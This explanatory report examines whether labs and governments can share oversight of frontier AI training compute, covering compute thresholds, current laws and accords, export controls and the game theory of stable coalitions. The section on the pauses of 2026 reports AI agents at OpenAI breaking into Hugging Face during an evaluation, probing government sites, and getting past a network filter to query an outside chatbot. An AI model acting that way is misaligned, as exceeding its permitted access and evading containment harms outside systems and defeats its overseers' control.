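# Can labs and governments share oversight of frontier AI compute in a stable way?

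## What is oversight of frontier compute, and what would it mean to share it?

Compute means the chips, and the running time on them, that companies use to train and run AI systems. A frontier training run is about as large as the largest run so far, or larger. In such a run, thousands of specialised chips adjust a model's numerical settings for weeks or months, until the model performs well on its training data. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives an estimate of 90 to 100 days for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Few companies can afford a frontier run, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that international governance could concentrate on 5 to 10 companies.

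Compute oversight is the set of rights to see, limit, approve, stop or allocate these large uses of chips. The main reason to divide these rights is that anyone who held all of them would have a great deal of power over how AI develops. One neutral referee could hold them all instead, but Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) judge in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that a referee whom all the major powers would trust is extremely difficult to find or create.

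### Counting a training run

Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP is a total, like kilometres driven, while FLOPS (operations per second) is a speed. Rules can set thresholds in either unit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) mentions proposals to begin closer scrutiny at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for a run, or at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOPS for a chip cluster's capacity.

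There are two common ways to do the count. The hardware count multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed actually used. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a language model of that name, uses this method as set out in the European Union's guidelines. In one training stage, 128 Nvidia chips ran for 1,021,968 seconds, a little under twelve days, at 85% of a peak of 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, which comes to 2.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The model count is an approximation. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses the standard one, which is six times the number of active parameters (the model's adjustable settings) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in training. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would come to 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A data-centre operator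 has most of the figures for the hardware count and the lab has those for the model count, so an overseer who obtained both could check one against the other.

The largest known training run is that of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, estimates that it used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, two thousand times as much as the Thomson stage. Epoch AI also finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Lawmakers base rules on such counts by setting a threshold, an amount of compute above which a duty to report, a licence requirement or a ban applies.

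### Why compute, and why its grip loosens

AI developers need three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that compute is by far the easiest to govern. Anyone can copy a published dataset or algorithm at almost no cost, and the United States government failed in the 1970s when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips are physical objects, so inspectors can count them, owners can deny others access to them, and computing time taken by one user is unavailable to another. Large clusters also need buildings, cooling and power supplies that are hard to hide, although a satellite image of a data centre does not show what its chips are computing.

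One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes nearly all advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Many other steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers. Belfield compares this with nuclear technology, where each controlled good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide.

Overseeing compute also works better before a model has been trained than afterwards. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), but a handful of chips can then run it. An overseer who misses the training run therefore has to look for far fewer chips.

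The main weakness of compute oversight is algorithmic progress. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute, so a threshold that covers every dangerous model this year may not do so later. Nobody knows the rate precisely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of language-model performance halved every 8.4 months (plausible range 4.5 to 14.3), which is a factor of 2.7 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a factor of 2 to 6, and Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60.

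The spread matters for policy. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 a year, a capability that needs 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today will need only 10<sup>25</sup> after about two years. If it falls by a factor of 60 a year, that takes about seven months. Barnett concludes that thresholds would have to fall over time, that a regime meant to last more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well, and that compute governance would likely become infeasible if one consumer chip were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that AI systems that do AI research could make that happen sooner.

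Small operators, however, may benefit less from algorithmic progress than the headline rates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the gains depend heavily on scale. For runs of around 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, ten years of progress may have brought a factor of only 20, against an estimate of 22,000 from work on larger models. But 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP is many orders of magnitude below anything a regulator would worry about, so it would be rash to rely on this result.

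As a result, the membership of any shared-control arrangement will change over time. The first model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP appeared in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects around 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Even a fixed threshold will therefore cover more and more models, and presumably more developers. Lowering it to keep up with better algorithms would add others. An agreement among the few companies at the frontier today would have to remain stable as developers who had no part in making it cross the threshold.

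### Five rights that different parties can hold

Sastry and colleagues sort the uses of compute governance into visibility, allocation and enforcement. The question of who shares power calls for a finer division, because setting a limit, approving a particular run and halting one can lie in different hands. Suppose a lab wants to carry out a run of 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a data centre that it rents abroad. An arrangement might look like this:

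| Right | What the holder can do | Who holds it in this example |
|---|---|---|
| To see | Learn who is using how much compute, and where | An international agency, through the cloud company's usage reports |
| To set limits | Choose the threshold and what follows from crossing it | A group of member states, by vote |
| To approve | Allow or refuse a particular run | A panel of regulators and rival labs |
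| To stop | Halt a run in progress | The country where the data centre stands |
| To allocate | Decide who gets chips or running time | The state that controls chip exports |

Versions of most of these are already in the literature. Belfield describes a path from advance notice of large runs to official pre-approval, with data centre audits and the power to halt runs that break the rules. Petrie and colleagues propose a tamper-proof unit on each chip that could enforce rules set by anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that begin a large job only after every party with authority over it has signed it cryptographically. They call this idea speculative and say it may be justified only in extreme cases.

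The rights depend on one another. A panel that approves runs but cannot see them must rely on the lab's description of them. In the table, the host country can cut the power to a run that everyone else has agreed to. This gives it a veto in practice, whether or not a treaty grants one, so a description of the formal voting rules can badly misstate who is in charge.

### The players

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading labs were using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The central estimates are about 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, the current name of xAI. The ranges are wide, and Google DeepMind may have been using more than OpenAI. On the central estimates, OpenAI accounts for a little over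 a quarter of the five labs' total, so no lab is close to a majority.

Labs often rent their compute rather than own it, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, so cloud companies are players too. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Chip designers such as Nvidia are also players, as are TSMC and ASML further up the supply chain. Google is a frontier lab, a cloud company and a chip designer, so an analyst who counts it as three players will get different answers from one who counts it once.

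The United States has far more AI compute than any other country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Epoch estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Even so, these figures don't justify leaving China out of shared oversight. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, more than SpaceXAI's total use at that date. The true number could be less than half that or more than twice it.

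Taiwan and the Netherlands matter because they host suppliers that nobody can quickly replace. Other governments have backed domestic projects that accounted for around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, although Epoch AI notes that companies appear to own most of these projects. International bodies are the weakest group so far. Belfield has proposed an International AI Agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and its leverage would come from a further agreement to sell advanced chips only to countries that comply.

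### Three ways for an arrangement to fail

If these parties agreed on how to divide the five rights, a group of them could later overturn the agreement. For example, the states with the most chips might vote to cut the international agency off from usage reports and keep the information for themselves. An analyst can test for this risk by comparing what the members of each possible group receive under the agreement with what they could get by acting together against it.

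A party might also never join. Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to manage a few such states, but that the whole regime could become unworkable if they held enough untracked hardware. A party deciding whether to join compares membership with staying outside while everyone else holds back. An outsider may be able to free-ride, benefiting from the safety that others' restraint produces without limiting itself.

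Finally, a member could sign and then cheat, say by training a model on chips hidden at a military site. Whether cheating is worthwhile depends on the gain from the secret run, the chance of discovery and the consequences of being caught. Barnett adds that honest states also have a problem, since each must convince its rivals that it has no hidden chips.

The tests are separate because an agreement can pass one and fail another. Perfect monitoring of members does not constrain a country that never signed. Even if no group would openly overturn an agreement, a member may still gain by concealing a data centre.

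### Coalitions and the core

The test for groups comes from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of what people can gain by acting together. A coalition is any group of players that can act together, and the grand coalition contains every player. A coalition's worth is the total payoff its members can secure without help from outsiders.

Say Ana, Ben and Carla run a market stall. All three together make a profit of $120 a day, any two of them make $60, and one person alone makes nothing. If they split the money equally, each gets $40. No two of them would gain by leaving the third, because they already get $80 between them and would make only $60 on their own. The equal split is therefore in the core, the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on for its own members. A split of $60, $40 and $20 is also in the core, though Carla may find it unfair, because the core tests whether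 a division is stable, not whether it is just.

Now suppose Ana and Ben are better traders and could earn $90 as a pair. The equal split gives them only $80 between them, so they will leave. Carla can keep them by giving each of them $5 from her share, which leaves Ana and Ben with $45 each and Carla with $30. This is a side payment, something of value that one player gives another in return for consent. It works because the three still earn more together than the pair could alone.

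Now suppose the $120 is already in the till, and any two of the three can vote on how to divide it. Ana and Ben take $60 each. Carla, left with nothing, offers Ana $70 and keeps $50. Ben then offers Carla $80 and keeps $40. This can continue indefinitely, because whoever holds any money can lose it to the other two. The core is empty, and side payments cannot make the bargain stable, since every new offer is itself a side payment.

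Shared oversight of compute can create a benefit that no smaller group can produce without full cooperation, such as confidence that nobody is training a dangerous model in secret. It can also allow a majority to vote itself chips, licences or markets at everyone else's expense.

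## Who can limit or stop a frontier training run today?

An American lab that decides in December 2026 to start a training run of 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in Texas, on chips already in place, would need nobody's permission. The lab decides when the run starts and ends, and the only other party that could easily switch it off is the owner of the data centre. Some governments have a right to information about the run, and the European Union can keep the finished model off its market. By contrast, the United States government has to license the sale if a Chinese company wants to buy the same chips.

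The main arrangements in December 2026 look like this:

| Arrangement | Right, and who holds it | Binding? | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs' internal decisions | Approve and stop: each lab, for its own runs | No outside duty | Several pauses in 2026 |
| EU AI Act | See, set limits, stop sales in the EU: EU institutions | Yes | Enforcement powers began in August 2026 |
| California and New York laws | See: state governments, through safety reports | Yes | California's since January 2026; New York's starts in January 2027 |
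| US executive order of June 2026 | See: federal agencies, before a model's release | No | Five companies had already agreed to government testing |
| White House Accord | See: auditors whom each lab hires | No | First deadline is 31 December 2026 |
| US export controls | Allocate: the US government | Yes | Repeatedly, most recently in November 2026 |
| US-China AI dialogue | See: each government, through incident alerts | No | One meeting in September; no working alert channel by mid-November |
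| San Francisco Declaration | None yet | No | Ten signatories, with working groups proposed |
| Dumfries House Principles | None | No | Published in December 2026 |

### Laws that apply to a run

The EU's AI Act comes closest to legal control. Regulators presume that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A developer that intends to offer such a model in the EU must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will cross it, so the notice can arrive before training ends. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, run its own tests and have a model restricted or recalled. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

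The European Commission can propose a different threshold, but either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block the change. This is the clearest existing case of public bodies sharing the right to set a limit. Labs and non-EU governments have no vote.

The sanctions work through the European market, however, so a lab willing to give up European customers could finish its run and use the model elsewhere. How much the sanctions restrain a lab depends on what it wants the model for. A company that earns its money from subscriptions would lose a lot of revenue, while one that mainly wanted the model to speed up its own research might lose little, at least for a while.

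American state laws mostly give officials a right to information about frontier AI. Neither California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act nor New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires a lab to get permission before it starts training. California's law covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The largest developers must publish their safety frameworks, and all covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's deadline is 72 hours. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of a frontier training run.

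### The pauses of 2026

As far as the public record shows, labs themselves decided on every halt to frontier training in 2026. In July, during a security evaluation, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents were probably responsible, which suggests that even the lab struggled to track what its systems were doing.

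OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

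OpenAI stopped another run in September, after an agent in training got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) quotes a much wider promise from the company to pause other training and tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) links the pause to different incidents, from the summer. It also reports that OpenAI would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

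In each of these cases the company chose to pause and could have reversed the decision the next day. OpenAI restarted its largest run in August on its own judgment. Its investors and cloud suppliers may have had some influence, but no outside body had a clear legal right to order or prolong any of these pauses. The pauses still had some value, since delay is expensive and both companies accepted it. But with no outside body in control, a rival had only the company's word for how much had stopped and for how long.

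Labs have also held back finished models. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April but gave access only to selected partners, because the model can find software vulnerabilities. Such a decision limits who can use a model but does not affect the training run that produced it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a partial remedy in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match this. Embedded evaluators could watch a run in progress, which would be better than reading a report afterwards. But they could only object to the run unless the lab also gave them the power to halt it.

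### Auditors and government testers

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). The companies were Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, assign an internal team to check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole process.

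The Accord has no legal force. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord provides for neither a government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. In effect, each lab chooses its own auditor, and the six companies are to meet regularly to work out standards among themselves. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the signatories as accepting that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but they set no date for doing so.

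On 3 December, administration officials met the companies to agree on deadlines. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* summarizes the White House statement. Each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026, and "will aim" to have its board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027. The companies also "committed to having in place minimum internal standards for internal controls" by the January date.

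This promise is narrower than some of the coverage implied. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, could easily lead readers to expect common rules for the industry, but the White House describes controls inside each company. Sputnik also quotes a commitment to announce, by the end of December, a roadmap for technical controls that stop models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways". Although a roadmap is only a plan, this may turn out to be the more useful part of the promise after the incidents at OpenAI.

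Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle did not sign, though they are three of the five largest owners of AI compute and could cut off a training run by a customer who rents it from them. No Chinese company signed either.

An older pledge had more members and, on paper, went further. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and China's Zhipu AI, promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. But according to FE News' *Historic first as companies across the globe agree safety commitments*, the companies were to define those thresholds themselves, with input from governments and others "as appropriate". Each company would also decide whether it had crossed them.

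The federal government can examine a model itself only after most of the training is over. An executive order Trump signed in June lets developers give federal agencies access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before release. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that the order explicitly rules out a licensing or permitting regime. The order also gives companies significant influence over which models the testing will cover.

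The industry had considerable influence over these terms. An earlier draft would have allowed 90 days of access, and companies had pushed for 14, according to Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026). Trump called off the first signing in May after David Sacks, a venture capitalist and his former AI adviser, warned that the measure would slow innovation.

The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* lists five companies that had already agreed to testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body: OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and later Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the AI safety campaign group the Future of Life Institute, argued in response to the order that the government also needs the power to block dangerous releases. That power would not have prevented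 the September incident at OpenAI, which happened during a training run, before there was a finished model to review.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The year's most open conflict between a lab and a government was about how the government could use a model. Anthropic, which had a contract with the US defence department, insisted that the department not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. In late February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. Anthropic went to court. The legal fight was still going on when the company announced Mythos in April, according to WHDH's *Trump signs an executive order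 that invites vetting of top AI models*.

Anthropic could refuse the new terms, and the government could stop buying from Anthropic and discourage others from doing so. Neither used a power over compute, but the episode matters for shared oversight because it shows that a government with no legal right to direct a lab's training can still seriously harm the lab in other ways.

It also casts some doubt on how voluntary the voluntary arrangements are. The June order gives the director of the National Security Agency a leading role in deciding which models qualify for scrutiny. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told reporters that the government could "weaponize" this discretion against companies it is clashing with, such as Anthropic. Anthropic still praised the order and signed the Accord in September. It may have agreed with both documents or felt pressure to support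 them, and outsiders have no good way to tell which. The difference matters because a company that signs under pressure might leave once the pressure eases.

### Chips as a veto

The United States government's strongest power over compute is its effective veto on chip sales to foreign buyers, which it already uses. Its export rules also cover many chips made abroad, including those from TSMC in Taiwan, because the makers rely on American technology. A buyer who needs a licence and doesn't get one cannot legally obtain the chips, regardless of what a treaty might promise.

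Most recently, on 16 November, the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the company involved has its headquarters in the United States. An American cloud company can presumably keep equipping a data centre in Malaysia, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for a licence. Whatever its security purpose, the rule also favours American companies, which already include the five largest owners of AI compute.

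The veto applies to new shipments, and now to remote use, but it cannot remove chips that a buyer already has. Smugglers have also got around it on a large scale, as Epoch AI's estimate for China suggests. And it weakens as the target finds substitutes. Washington allows Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China under licence, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that there had been a "paucity" of Chinese orders because China was developing competing chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. China's own chips are still a small part of the total, so for now the shortage of orders looks more like Chinese policy than proof that the substitutes are good enough.

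Control over chip policy is also divided within the US government. The November rule is formally a Commerce Department rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, and Bessent had publicly complained about Commerce's delays in restricting certain Nvidia chips. Trump held back tougher limits before his November trip to China so as not to "insult" his hosts. He has also suggested that Nvidia could sell China its more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones exist. Anyone negotiating with Washington over chips would have to work out which of these officials or agencies could keep a promise.

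Other governments also have vetoes over the chip supply chain. The Dutch government licenses exports of ASML's more advanced lithography machines. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) mentions opposition in the Netherlands to a new American measure to curb China's access to chips. Taiwan could in principle hold up TSMC's exports. These separate vetoes don't amount to shared control, because no common procedure obliges the holders to decide together.

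### Agreements between governments

The closest thing to such a procedure is Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on technology supply chains. On 15 November the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine partners in the group: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. In the text given in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories affirm "cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies", so each country keeps its own policy. They also resolved to set up working groups on matters such as supply-chain cooperation and security, and five have been proposed so far.

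Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands was among the ten signatories. The Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were due to sign the following week, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), which cites the Financial Times and the American official in charge.

Singapore's experience suggests that the declaration changes little. Singapore signed on 15 November, and the next day it was on the list of five countries that need American licences for advanced chips, so membership evidently did not exempt it. The working groups may eventually give partners some influence over such decisions, but the declaration gives them no vote on export rules and no right to a share of the chips.

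The United States and China have a much more limited arrangement. In September they held the first official dialogue on AI within their trade talks and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected them to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The alert channel would give each government a narrow right to see that depended on the other's willingness to report.

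Even this channel was not working by mid-November. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which draws on Reuters' reporting, says that communication still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, put the next dialogue on 27 November. It is unclear whether the meeting went ahead.

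Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but neither government put this in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi called for coordination on AI safety risks, while Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The two governments could still exchange warnings, but a common limit on training runs seems unlikely while Trump holds that position.

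Britain has tried a different way to bring the companies together. On 4 December, King Charles III hosted AI executives at Buckingham Palace to launch ten Dumfries House Principles, which the companies had helped to draft. One principle is that "technical power confers no right to govern", and another is that red lines, for example on AI that replicates itself, should rest on international agreement. According to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026), no company has formally signed the principles, and they come with no enforcement or reporting. WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes leaders of the G20, a group of major economies, will ratify a global agreement on AI in November 2027. He would need Trump to support the agreement, or at least not to oppose it.

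### Who holds each right

Labs and governments share only access to information about training runs, and some parties have more access than others. The European Commission can demand information by law, and American states can demand some of it. Federal testers see what a lab volunteers, and auditors under the Accord will see what their client agrees to show them. None of these parties can yet monitor a training run continuously.

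EU institutions share among themselves the right to set limits for the European market. Elsewhere, each lab sets its own limits, though the six signatories of the Accord may develop common standards.

Only the lab itself approves its training runs and has the right to stop them, though in practice a data centre owner could also stop a run by cutting off the power or the service. The US government might be able to halt a domestic run under general emergency powers, but it has not tried, and the lab would probably challenge the order in court.

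The US government has more say than anyone else over who gets advanced chips, because it can block their export to most of the world without asking its allies or the labs. Its export rules don't let it withhold chips from a training run inside the United States.

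## Can a majority of labs and governments divide control in a way that lasts?

Nobody votes on frontier training runs today, but suppose labs and governments set up a board that controlled large uses of compute by majority vote. If the board mainly divided something of fixed value, such as a limited supply of permits for frontier runs, a new majority could always form to overturn the division. But a stable division can exist if full cooperation prevents a disaster that smaller groups could not prevent, provided that any group that breaks away gets fairly little by itself.

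The theorems behind these answers are well established, but no published paper appears to have worked out the core of a compute-oversight game. The payoffs in the examples below are therefore illustrative rather than estimated.

### The core as a set of conditions

Let N be the set of all players, v(S) the worth of a coalition S, and x(S) the total the members of S receive under a division x. The division is in the core if x(N) = v(N), meaning the players divide exactly what they produce together, and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

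Osborne and Rubinstein (1994) give this definition in *The Core*, a chapter of *A Course in Game Theory*. It applies to games with transferable payoff, in which one player can give payoff to another without loss. They assume that the full group produces at least as much together as it would if split into separate coalitions. They also assume that a coalition's worth doesn't depend on what outsiders do. That assumption is doubtful for AI, because one company's recklessness could harm everyone.

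Voting can be modeled as a simple game, in which a coalition is worth 1 if it can make the decision and 0 if it cannot. The 1 stands for the whole prize, whatever its size in dollars or chips.

### Three members and two votes

Imagine that a lab, a cloud company and a government sit on the board, that any two of them can decide who gets the permits, and that they can sell permits to one another. Call their shares a, b and c. In a stable division each pair must already have the whole prize, since otherwise the pair would vote to take it:

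a + b ≥ 1, a + c ≥ 1, b + c ≥ 1

Adding the three conditions counts every share twice, so 2(a + b + c) ≥ 3. The shares must total at least 3/2, but the prize is only 1, so no division meets all three conditions and the core is empty.

As with the money in the market stall's till, the members could keep outbidding one another (shares in percent):

| Step | Lab | Cloud company | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
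| The lab and the cloud company split the permits | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| The government wins over the lab | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| The cloud company wins over the government | 0 | 45 | 55 |
| The lab wins over the cloud company | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Both members of each new majority gain from the change, yet after three changes the original division returns. Osborne and Rubinstein show that when any odd number of players, three or more, divide a fixed prize by majority vote, the core is empty, meaning that some majority could gain by changing any given division. In simple games generally, the core is non-empty only if some player has a veto.

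### A test for any game

Real boards would have unequal members, and some coalitions would be worth more than others. Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley independently found a theorem that gives a test for all such cases. Shapley published his version in *On balanced sets and cores* (1967).

Osborne and Rubinstein explain the theorem as a problem of dividing time. Each player has one unit of time to spread over the coalitions it could join. A coalition that is active for half the time needs all its members for that half and produces half its worth. The core is non-empty if and only if no such timetable produces more than v(N).

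If each pair on the three-member board is active half the time, every member is fully occupied and the three pairs produce 3 × 1/2 × 1 = 3/2. This is more than the 1 that the full group has, so the core is empty.

One half of the theorem, that no timetable beats v(N) if a core division exists, is easy to prove. In a core division, each coalition receives at least its worth, so a timetable's output is at most the sum of what its coalitions receive, each weighted by the time that coalition is active. Each player's time adds up to 1, so this sum counts every player's share exactly once and equals v(N). The converse, that a core division exists whenever no timetable beats v(N), takes a geometric argument.

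The test is more useful when the players differ. Suppose a large state and three smaller ones could together produce a benefit of 1. The large state can secure 3/4 with any one of the others, and the three smaller states can secure 3/4 without it. If each pair that includes the large state is active a third of the time, and the three smaller states are active as a group two thirds of the time, the total output is (3 × 1/3 + 2/3) × 3/4 = 5/4. This exceeds 1, so the core is empty, even though full cooperation produces more than any smaller group. The large state needs only one partner, but the others can do without it, and there are too many good alternatives to the full agreement.

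### The price of stability

The argument for three members extends to any board of n equal members on which any k can take the whole prize, which is worth 1. A division lasts only if every group of k already receives at least 1. On average, a group of k receives k/n of the total, so the total must be at least n/k. Giving each member 1/k meets this minimum exactly. Someone outside the board would therefore have to add n/k − 1 to the prize.

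| Votes needed | Total needed for stability | Outside subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 3/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 of 5 | 5/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 of 5 | 5/4 | 1/4 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 51 of 101 | 101/51 | about 0.98 |

Under simple majority rule, a large board needs a subsidy almost as big as the prize to be stable. Under a two-thirds rule, the subsidy is half the prize, whether the board has three members or three hundred. Higher quotas need smaller subsidies because fewer groups can seize the prize, and under unanimity only the full board can.

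*The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2009) introduced this minimum subsidy as the "cost of stability". The outside party pays it only if all the players stay together, and the players may divide it as they like. *Bounds on the Cost of Stabilizing a Cooperative Game* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2018) gives the formula for equal votes and shows that, when the core is empty, the subsidy in any game equals the amount by which the value of the best timetable exceeds v(N). For the four states above, the subsidy is 1/4.

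In their example, a $5 million X-ray machine can serve two hospitals, and a $9 million machine can serve three. Buying the larger machine is efficient, but however the three hospitals divide the bill, some pair will pay at least $6 million together and would rather buy the smaller machine. If the mayor contributes $1.5 million, each hospital pays $2.5 million, and no pair can save money by leaving.

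The subsidy also depends on which groups can win, as well as how many members they need. Suppose any of seven particular trios on a seven-member board can decide, and every two trios share exactly one member. Each member belongs to three trios. Each trio must receive at least 1 in total, and adding up the trios' receipts counts every member three times, so the board as a whole must receive at least 7/3. The subsidy is 4/3, compared with 3/4 if any four of the seven members could decide. Such patterns could arise in practice if a few states with the right mix of chips, factories and data centres could act without everyone else.

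The main difficulty with applying this to compute is finding an outsider with enough money. The United States could not stabilise a board on which it sits just by paying the other members, because the payments would come out of its own share and give it more reason to join a breakaway majority. Governments could more plausibly subsidise an agreement among labs alone, perhaps through contracts or access to public data centres. But they would have to end the subsidy for every lab if one left. A government that still wanted the remaining labs to cooperate would be tempted to keep subsidising them, and the labs might well foresee this.

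Members could instead face a penalty for leaving. *Least cores in energy community games* (Bigi, Fioriti and colleagues, 2025) studies households and firms that share electricity. It looks for the least core, the set of divisions that maximize the smallest margin by which any coalition's share exceeds what it could get on its own. If the core is empty, this margin is negative, and its size is the smallest penalty that would keep every coalition from leaving. For example, suppose any three members of a five-member board can take a prize worth 1. An equal split gives three members 0.6 in total, so the penalty for breaking away together must be at least 0.4.

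If a penalty deters a majority from breaking away, nobody has to impose it. The breakaway majority would control the board, so the board could not impose the penalty. Chip suppliers outside the majority could, as long as the majority depended on them.

### When cooperation creates something

So far the prize has mostly been fixed, but the case for compute oversight is that it could make everyone safer. Suppose five identical players can avoid a disaster by all cooperating, and that this is worth 1 in total. If any division is in the core, the equal split is too, because averaging a stable division over all the ways of swapping the players gives the equal split and keeps it stable. So we only need to check whether any group could get more than 0.2 per member on its own.

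The core is non-empty only if no three players can secure more than 0.6 and no four can secure more than 0.8. One player must also be limited to 0.2 and two to 0.4, but the larger groups are usually the greater threat. Osborne and Rubinstein give the corresponding result for three players, where the limit for a pair is 2/3.

The core can be empty even when full cooperation is the best outcome for the group as a whole. If any four of the five players could secure 0.9 without the fifth, a stable division would need a total of at least 5/4 × 0.9 = 1.125, which is more than all five can secure together.

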